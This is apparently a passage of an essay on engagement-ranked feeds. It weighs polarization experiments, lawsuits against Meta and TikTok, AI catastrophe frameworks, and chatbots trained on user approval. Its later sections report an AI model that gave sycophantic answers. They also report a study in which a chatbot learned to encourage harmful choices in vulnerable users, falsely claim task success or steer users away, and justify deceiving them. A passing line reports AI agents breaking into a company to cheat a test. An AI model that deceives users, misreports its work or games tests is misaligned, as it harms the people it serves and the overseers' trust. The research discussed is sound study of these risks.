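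The combined effect on an index of affective polarization was 0.027 SD. The 2020 experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the two results don't conflict. As *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* points out, they also tested different changes, since a chronological feed doesn't select for constructive posts.

The benefits were narrow. The researchers had chosen ten outcomes in advance, and seven of them, including empathy with opponents, knowledge of the news and support for political violence, showed no significant effect. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Even if none of the ten outcomes had really changed, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But all five rankings shifted polarization in the same direction,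 which makes a fluke less likely.

Less polarization did not always mean less use. With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X. Both differences are trivial, but the increase on X gives some reason to doubt that its usual ranking maximizes use.

### From volunteers to a whole society

The people in these experiments were not typical users. In the 2020 experiment on reshares, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. The researchers weighted the results to allow for such differences, but could adjust only for traits they had measured. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics, about a quarter of those they screened. People who see a lot of politics may respond more because they get a larger dose,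 or less because they have already made up their minds.

The experiments were also short compared with the years many participants had already spent on these platforms. Three months may be too little time for a new feed to change someone's political identity. A short test can also exaggerate an effect if people react to something unfamiliar and then get used to it.

A longer experiment with a perfect sample would still miss some effects, because it changes the feeds of only a few thousand people while the rest of the platform stays the same. Suppose ranking rewards hostility, and writers respond by raising the share of hostile posts from 10% to 20%. A chronological feed would then show 20% hostile posts, and a ranked feed, which favors them, might show 25%. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find a difference of 5 percentage points. On a platform that had never ranked posts, only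 10% would be hostile, so the full effect of ranking is 15 points. The experiment can't detect the other 10 points because they affect both groups equally.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts larger effects if a whole platform adopted its rankings. Its browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized people also share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians might write differently if different posts did well. This is still a forecast, though, and creators might equally learn to write posts that are no kinder but that the software scores as compassionate.

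One way to look for effects on a whole society is to study a change that a platform made for everybody. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) does this for Facebook's January 2018 update, which gave shares and reactions more weight. The paper starts with a model in which a like or share earns an article bonus points, much like the ranking that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested. In this model, a larger bonus increases engagement, misinformation and polarization if people with extreme views like and share more readily than moderates. If everyone is equally ready to like and share, a larger bonus reduces misinformation and polarization, because most people are moderate and push moderate articles up the list.

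Germano and colleagues then used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who formed their opinions through the internet, or who used Facebook, with people who didn't, before and after the update. They conclude that the update contributed to more extreme views and more affective polarization.

This method can pick up some of what randomised experiments miss, because writers, friends and politicians all faced the new ranking at once. But nobody assigned people to use Facebook at random, so anything else in 2018 that affected people online more than others could produce the same pattern. One possibility is the general election Italy held that March. The comparison would also miss any effect that spread to people offline, for instance through angrier politicians.

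### Has an algorithm learned to change people?

These experiments provide evidence that ranking affects people, that its effects last, and that a platform's feed favours one political side. They don't directly test the separate claim that an algorithm has learned to change people because this earns it more reward.

There is good evidence that ranking affects people. When Piccardi and colleagues randomly varied only the amount of hostile content in people's feeds, their feelings about their political opponents changed. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own algorithm affected political opinions. These effects are modest, and a different change to the feed may have none.

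There is less evidence that the effects last. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer, but the new rankings were still running during the final survey, so its results can't show what would happen once they stopped. The best evidence is that people on X kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. But Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the algorithm's effects persist by comparing two groups with different histories. A more direct test would have included a third group that spent seven weeks with the algorithm and then seven weeks without it.

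As for political lean, Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that participants would see in each tab:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal posts, both for Democrats and for everyone else. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones, which is unsurprising because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

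These figures don't show why. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months by then, and an owner's preferences could affect the ranking. But an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Musk bought the company. Conservative posts might have got more of the reactions that the formula rewarded. Other platforms, or X in another year, could lean differently.

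The remaining claim is user tampering. People on X who turned the algorithm on changed their views, followed new accounts and used the platform more. User tampering could explain these effects, but so could a myopic ranker that picked whatever was likely to get a reaction, or a human editor with strong opinions. In the experiments that reordered posts, the researchers chose the change themselves, so the results show how people respond to a new ranking, regardless of who or what designed it.

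In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, the AI researchers Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) write that algorithms optimised for engagement "produce polarization as a byproduct of success". This is more modest than the claim that algorithms learn to tamper with users, because a by-product requires no learned strategy, but it is still too confident. Trivedi and colleagues cite Germano and colleagues, whose survey evidence isn't randomised, and Milli and colleagues, who measured how people felt just after reading tweets. Neither of the randomised comparisons between ranked and chronological feeds found a change in affective polarization.

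The experiments bear on whether tampering could increase a system's reward. Everitt and colleagues' two conditions for an instrumental goal were that a system can cause an event and that the event increases its reward. Piccardi and colleagues' results support the first condition, because they show that a ranking can make people more hostile to their political opponents within a week. The results give no clear evidence on the second. Neither group's time on X, likes or reposts changed significantly, and hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts.

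Even a clear change in engagement would have been hard to interpret, because either the different posts or a change in the people reading them could have caused it. To tell which, researchers could return everyone to the same ordinary feed after the experiment and count their clicks for another few months. If the people who had become more hostile then clicked more, an algorithm with a long enough planning horizon could get more clicks by making people more hostile.

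## In what sense are recommendation algorithms out of control?

Someone who calls a feed "out of control" may mean that the software resists correction, that its makers can't predict what it does, that they could correct it but choose not to, or that competition keeps any one company from correcting it. People often treat evidence for one of these complaints as proof of another.

### Does the software resist correction?

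AI safety researchers fear systems that deceive their testers, seek power or avoid shutdown. Justin Rosenstein, a former Facebook engineer who helped create the like button, gives a recent example of software escaping its limits. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026), he writes that AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

Nobody has published evidence of a feed doing anything comparable, and a ranker like X's has few ways to do so. It only predicts reactions, and engineers set the weights on those predictions. X raised its penalty for unwanted posts four times between August and December 2026, and the ranker's predictions could not have prevented those changes. In the 2020 election experiment, Meta turned off ranking for thousands of people for about three months.

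An owner can also switch off the whole service. In April 2026, Meta warned that it might withdraw its apps from New Mexico if a court there granted the state's "burdensome" demands, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. The state's attorney general called the warning a PR stunt, but neither side doubted that Meta could withdraw the apps.

However, stopping a feed doesn't undo its effects. People on X who had found new accounts through the ranked feed kept following them after it was turned off. The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution that spreads into the real world, and pollution can remain after a factory closes.

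Users might also protest if a company removed a feed they had grown attached to. Their protests would make the feed harder to remove, but this is true of any popular product and can happen without any planning by the ranker.

### Can its makers predict it?

For its documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*, the BBC interviewed about a dozen whistleblowers and insiders from Meta and TikTok, and it reported their accounts in March 2026. One of them, Ruofan Ding, worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024. According to Mint's *TikTok and Meta's algorithm race compromised safety for engagement, say whistleblowers*, Ding called the algorithms a "black box" that is hard to scrutinise and said the engineers relied on safety teams to make sure harmful posts came down.

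A platform's engineers can't foresee which video a given user will see at 9 p.m., but they can use an A/B test to estimate fairly well how much a new version adds to total watch time. They are much worse at foreseeing effects they don't measure, and they are sometimes wrong even about the ones they do. For example, the video platform that promoted celebrities' bedtime messages was trying to reduce late-night use, but late-night use increased.

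Frequent changes add to the difficulty. Ding said that TikTok refined its algorithm every week. If one change damages users' sleep but the damage takes three months to appear in surveys, the engineers will have made about a dozen further changes by then. Unless they kept some users on the old version, they will struggle to tell which change caused the damage.

Engineers can remove misogynistic videos or change a ranker's weights even if they can't explain why it shows those videos to a 14-year-old. The main effect of unpredictability is that they start correcting the system only after it has done harm. Safety researchers worry more about unpredictability in systems whose first failure could do irreversible harm.

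### Do the companies choose not to correct it?

Some of the BBC's witnesses described harm that their employers knew about. An engineer at Meta said that management had told staff to let more "borderline" content into feeds to compete with TikTok. Borderline content is harmful but legal, such as conspiracy theories and misogynistic posts. MyJoyOnline quotes the engineer as saying, "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down."

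Matt Motyl, a senior researcher at Meta, said the company launched Reels, its rival to TikTok, in 2020 without adequate safeguards. *Inside TikTok-Meta algorithm war* (The News International, 2026) reports that Motyl gave the BBC internal research which found 75% more bullying and harassment, 19% more hate speech and 7% more violence or incitement on Reels than in Instagram's main feed. Another internal study described a "path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". A former senior employee said Meta assigned 700 people to growing Reels but refused the safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten election staff.

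A member of TikTok's safety team, whom the BBC called "Nick", showed reporters the internal dashboard for complaints. Nick said managers told staff to handle some politicians' cases before reports of posts that put children at risk, because the company wanted to keep good relations with people who could regulate or ban it.

TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said it doesn't put political content ahead of safety. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its investments in safety and its special accounts for teenagers.

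The accounts vary in strength as evidence. The engineer, who used the phrase "sort of told us", may have misunderstood why management relaxed the rules. The figures for Reels come from documents, but they compare two products that may attract different users and posts, so they can't show how much ranking contributed to the gap. They do make it hard for Meta to argue that nobody there had noticed the gap. The engineer also described people deciding which posts to allow, rather than software learning a tactic.

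Juries heard similar claims in 2026. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M., who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to The Straits Times' *US jury finds Meta, YouTube liable in social media addiction trial*, the jurors found that both companies were negligent in designing and running their platforms, knew or should have known of the danger to minors, and failed to give a warning that a reasonable operator would have given. Nine of the twelve jurors also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The companies had blamed K.G.M.'s home life for the harm and disputed how much she used the apps.

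The jury awarded $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls this the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications rather than particular posts. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (KOGO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

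A day before that verdict, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, after finding that it knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that in August, Judge Biedscheid added $567 million for treatment and prevention, bringing the total to $942 million. He also limited teenagers in the state to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, but declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, which the state argued create harmful feedback loops. Meta said it would appeal.

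A finding of negligence assumes that the company could have acted differently. If feeds were out of control in the sense that their makers could not correct them, the makers would have had a better defence. But the Los Angeles verdict concerns one person, and no other jury in that series of test cases had ruled on the claim by early November, because the next cases ended before trial. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant in one of those cases, settled two days before opening statements.

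NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified in August that the company's culture made safety features practically impossible to deliver, and that only Mark Zuckerberg could have changed this. If Béjar is right, Zuckerberg had control over Facebook's feed but didn't use it.

### Does competition prevent correction?

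Zuckerberg might reply that a company that restrains itself only sends its users to a rival. Suppose two apps each earn 100 a year from teenagers. If both set time limits, each loses 10 in advertising but avoids 15 in legal costs and reputational damage. If only one sets them, it loses 30 because teenagers move to the other app, which gains 20.

| | Rival sets limits | Rival sets no limits |
|---|---|---|
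| Earnings with limits | 105 | 85 |
| Earnings without limits | 120 | 100 |

Each app earns 15 more without limits, whatever its rival does, so both end up at 100, although both companies would prefer 105. A binding agreement between them would solve the problem, and so would larger penalties for the harm. If limits saved each company more than 30, it would adopt them regardless of what its rival did.

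Meta has now signed a contract that reflects this logic. On August 26, 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, it settled claims by the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $12 billion is guaranteed and the other $5 billion depends on rivals. Some reports give $18 billion because they include a separate agreement with Texas, as *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026) explains. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal within a day.

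Several of the limits for users under 18 will tighten if other platforms accept similar terms:

| Term | Now | If rivals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, which only a parent can lift | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block, which only a parent can lift | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payment to the states | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an obvious interest in seeing TikTok and YouTube restricted too, but the claim has some support. In the 2020 experiment, people who lost their ranked feeds on Facebook or Instagram spent part of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. Judge Biedscheid accepted a version of the argument when he wrote that ordering age verification for Meta alone would be "inequitable and unduly injurious".

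Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, could find no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok followed a month later in Alabama, agreeing to pay the state $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's. She also objects that private settlements let governments obtain restrictions that the First Amendment might forbid them to pass as laws, and that users have no real chance to challenge these restrictions.

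These deals suggest that a company will restrain itself somewhat even if its rivals don't, though competition limits how far it will go. Meta accepted a two-hour limit whatever its rivals did, and made only the second hour conditional. It could also afford to lose some users. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, which is about 3% of Meta's annual profit and less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Under so little financial strain, Meta chose how much to restrain itself, even if competition made each further step more expensive.

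The settlement also leaves most of the ranking unchanged. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, and parents will be able to require it, but Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* notes that the engagement-based feed remains the default. Infinite scroll also stays. Optional protections may reach few people. According to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, an internal document at the trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which Meta had publicly promoted. An independent auditor will check what Meta does, but the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding and the public may never see the data.

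### Is the economy the misaligned party?

Rosenstein thinks that misalignment comes from what the economy rewards, and that people look for it elsewhere. As a young engineer he hoped that likes would connect friends, but addiction was more profitable than connection. He describes corporations as "reward hacking" and argues that AI will pursue whatever the economy rewards. If he is right, a company that fixed its ranker would soon replace it with one that earned as much as the original. He wants the public to decide what the economy rewards, and points to more than 40 American cities where residents have helped decide how to spend over $400 million of public money.

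This explains why a company might leave a known problem alone, but it explains less well the failures that the company didn't want. Misleading thumbnails annoyed both YouTube and its users, and the staff who promoted bedtime videos were trying to reduce use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that cares only about its users' happiness still makes them waste time, because it misreads their behaviour. A charity running a feed would also have to choose something to measure, and it could choose badly. Profit doesn't explain all the toxicity either, since discussions on Usenet, which had no ranking for engagement, were about as toxic as those on Facebook and Twitter.

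Rosenstein concedes part of this, calling technical alignment "critical" and giving the example of someone who asks for a clean house and gets one flooded with bleach. But he argues that even perfect technical alignment wouldn't be enough, because a company that wanted a more addictive feed would get one.

A company also differs from a misaligned machine in the ways that matter most for control. A court can question a company's managers under oath, fine it and send in an auditor. Unlike a ranker, a company has employees who can reveal what it does, and most of what the public knows about these feeds came from employees who disagreed with their employer.

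### Could catastrophe come without a rogue machine?

People might lose control of AI by losing the ability to correct a process that involves many machines and companies. Feeds have more to do with this kind of loss of control than with machines that resist their makers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they mean to cause it. Stuart Russell, who also made the case against click-maximising feeds, argues here with Andrew Critch that focusing on one misaligned machine isn't enough. The table adds an example from feeds to each of their six types.

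| Type of risk | Example from feeds |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each platform loosens its rules because the others have |
| Bigger effects than expected | A button meant for friends changes how millions of teenagers see themselves |
| Worse effects than expected | Ranking by clicks fills a site with misleading headlines |
| Wilful indifference | Managers accept harm they know about, as the BBC's insiders allege |
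| Criminal use | Fraudsters learn which posts the ranking will carry to likely victims |
| Use by states | A government floods another country's feeds with propaganda |

Their example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off US share prices in minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a milder case in which competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings for their users and the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Every system works as intended, but people go hungry because restaurants with empty tables are fully booked.

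#### The production web

Critch and Russell's catastrophic version is a story in which companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. The software becomes good enough to replace the managers, and then most other workers. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can supply themselves with materials, factories and electricity and no longer need human workers or customers. Their objectives, copied from earlier business leaders, include profit and market share but not the survival of humanity. The companies gradually use up farmland, water and oxygen, and by the time people agree to stop them, they already rely on the companies for basic needs.

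Feeds play no direct part in this chain, but they resemble its middle, where each company adopts software because its rivals have. Critch and Russell also compare the imagined industry to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate because the companies interfered.

The weakest step is the closed loop, which requires automated companies to obtain everything they need without human customers, owners or governments that could cut off their electricity or seize their property. Social media companies are far from this because their advertisers pay to reach people, so Instagram's business would collapse if everyone stopped looking at it.

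#### Many small harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the work on user tampering, contrasts two kinds of catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A "decisive" catastrophe would be an event such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an "accumulative" one, AI adds to manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, distrust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms make one another worse and weaken the institutions that would normally repair them. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack, causes an irreversible collapse.

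Feeds clearly belong at the start of this chain, because they can spread propaganda, increase hostility and reduce trust. The middle step is less clear, because it requires harms to build up faster than society repairs them. Suppose new harms add 5 points of damage a year and society repairs a fifth of the accumulated damage annually. The damage will level off at 25 points (5 ÷ 0.2). If society repairs only a twentieth each year, the damage heads towards 100 points and passes 50 after about 14 years. If 50 points makes society fragile enough to collapse, the damage would reach that level only at the slower rate of repair.

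A feed could therefore do more harm by making it harder for a society to fix its problems than by adding new ones. People who distrust the news and despise the other party may find it harder to agree on any remedy, including one for feeds. The field experiments give only modest support for this, and none measured whether a society had become worse at solving its problems.

#### Losing influence gradually

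*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with the reasons institutions serve people. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create ideas and pass them on.

If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in all these roles, competition will push institutions to use it. Institutions will then need people less and have less reason to look after them. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in others, for example when companies that hardly need workers use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Eventually, people may be unable to regain their influence, even though no machine planned to take it. David Krueger, who led the work on hidden incentives in myopic systems, co-wrote the paper, so this fear comes from within AI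 safety research.

Feeds belong to the cultural part of the argument. Software already decides which of the ideas people write will spread. If software also wrote most of the posts, and read and answered them, people would matter less at every stage. Feeds also cast some doubt on how much being needed protects people. Platforms badly need people's attention but not necessarily their approval, and they have served people poorly in some respects.

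The step from needing people less to ignoring them permanently is the hardest to establish. People who lost their jobs to AI would still have votes and legal rights, and could use them to tax automated companies or ban some uses of AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such rights may not last once a government no longer depends on its citizens. Some governments that live on oil revenue are a discouraging precedent, but many countries also support people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners.

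Newspapers reported in 2021 that Facebook knew Instagram could harm teenagers. The states sued in 2023 and got their limits in 2026. According to Mondaq, Australia was the first of at least seven countries to act against children's use of social media. Institutions can evidently still push back against some of the world's richest companies, but it took them about five years to get a daily time limit for teenagers. Trivedi and colleagues point out that companies can change AI models in days, while laws and social norms take years to change. A five-year delay may be acceptable for a feed but much too long for a technology that replaces most workers in that time.

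### Are feeds an existential risk?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to extinguish intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Tristan Harris argued in the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* that social media algorithms are such a risk. *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* (2020), a discussion among effective altruists, shows that his claim had little support even among people who take existential risks seriously.

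One sceptic there called many of the effects "terrible" but saw no route from them to an existential catastrophe, unless perhaps surveillance led to a permanent worldwide dictatorship. That is a high standard, since leaded petrol and cigarettes did enormous harm without threatening humanity's future. Others doubted some of the harms themselves. They cited research suggesting that false news and echo chambers are smaller problems than many people believe, and a book by Hugo Mercier which argues that people are less gullible than they seem. The modest effects found in later experiments fit this view.

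A defender replied that anyone who fears a machine that maximises paperclips should also fear recommenders, which were then the most sophisticated maximisers in existence and had received more money and computing power than GPT-3, an early large language model. The reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. But the thesis implies only that a highly intelligent recommender could have a trivial goal, not that today's recommenders are highly intelligent. Companies have also since put vastly more money into language models.

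Another participant gave more specific reasons for concern. A few companies control the most capable feeds, and these feeds select what billions of people see, have an incentive to maximise use over a long period, and could fail in ways that nobody notices. The long period is doubtful, because the ranker that X has published counts only immediate reactions. If a company gave a much more capable system control of its feed and a long planning horizon, the other reasons would become more worrying.

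A stranger possibility from the same discussion is that algorithms could gradually persuade people to become "lesser forms of themselves". Each generation would be deceived into willingly accepting a slightly easier and shallower life, until people wanted nothing that earlier generations would have considered worthwhile. This would be existential in Bostrom's sense if it were permanent. It would require far stronger influence than anyone has measured, over nearly everybody and for generations. It would also be hard to recognise, because parents have always complained about what their children want.

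The more defensible claim is that feeds are a risk factor, meaning that they make other catastrophes more likely. For instance, they might absorb public attention during a deadly pandemic. Nobody has found a way to measure any of the three numbers in the following example, so all of them are invented. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe this century is 10%, poor public debate raises it to 10.5%, and feeds cause a tenth of that increase. Feeds would then add 0.05 percentage points, or 1 chance in 2,000. Given what is at stake, that would be a very serious harm and well worth some effort to reduce.

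## Do chatbots trained on user approval join the two threats?

A feed can only arrange existing posts, while a chatbot writes its own messages, adapts them to the person it is talking to and can reason through a problem before it answers. Companies can still train a chatbot on the reactions of ordinary users, the same kind of signal that drives a feed. Such a chatbot would combine the objective that critics of feeds complain about with abilities that AI safety researchers fear.

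### How approval becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on people hired to judge a chatbot's answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) instead used the reactions of the chatbot's own users. A user can press on a reply to add a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained one model on a million replies to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. They then trained a chatbot to write replies with a high predicted probability, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

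As with X's ranker, software predicts a reaction and people decide how much weight the prediction gets. Han and colleagues tried three weights on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

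The 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also kept saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the training had rewarded farewells.

A system trained to maximise time spent would probably not have learned to end conversations early, so approval and engagement are different proxies. The team still chose hearts partly because they were linked to engagement. When the share of replies that got a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

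Han and colleagues say their method for training chatbots drew on the way recommendation systems learn from clicks and likes.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

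OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal has the other 0.8, the totals are

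Candid: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.74

Flattering: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.66

If the weight on ratings rises to 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The GPT-4o update did well on the standard evaluations, and users in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' responses and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

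A New York Times account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees is less flattering to OpenAI. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success. If these accounts are right, OpenAI trained the model on immediate approval and then selected it for how often users returned over days and weeks, much as A/B tests can extend the horizon of a myopic ranker.

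But the update doesn't explain all of ChatGPT's flattery. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already begun to receive emails in March from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation.

### Where does the flattery come from?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that training on people's preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three open language models, using the copies that developers had published from each stage of training. Models usually learn from example answers before they learn from preferences. After the examples alone, these models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased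 the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

If this is typical, chatbots may learn flattery more from the examples developers select than from users' tastes. But the study used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on fixed datasets. It can't show what happens when a company trains on its own users' reactions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition under which preference training increases flattery: flattering answers must be more common among the model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose 30 of 100 sample answers are flattering. Training towards the 10 highest-scoring answers will increase flattery if 6 of them are flattering, and reduce it if only 2 are. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce flattery, and it did both in Yang and colleagues' comparisons. There is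 some reason to expect human ratings to favour flattery, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data published by the AI company Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

### Learning whom to deceive

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce something worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

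| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
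| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The smoking example is the closest to user tampering. The chatbot's first message changed the user's behavior, and the user's experience then raised the rating of its next message. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but the system in it learned to change people because doing so increased its later reward.

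In the first version of the therapy conversations, every user rewarded bad advice. The researchers then changed most of the users to independent people who rewarded sound advice, so that only a minority, who were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, still rewarded bad advice. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation, including when that information did not state outright that they were gullible. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

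An example shows why training would lead a chatbot to single out such a small group. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and the other 2 reward encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone the same can get at most 98 thumbs-up, while one that tells the users apart can get 100. The whole gain comes from harming two people, but the company would see satisfaction rise from 98% to 100%. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰).

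Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The team also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations so that the chatbot wouldn't learn from them, which often helped. But in the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, and the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

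The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, they scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores but didn't make them much safer with vulnerable users.

The researchers also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. This resembles the intent that some definitions of manipulation require, but Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

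No real people took part in the experiment. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The training covered conversations of only one or two turns. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted deception if some users reward it, but it provides little evidence about long-range planning.

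### What happens to real people?

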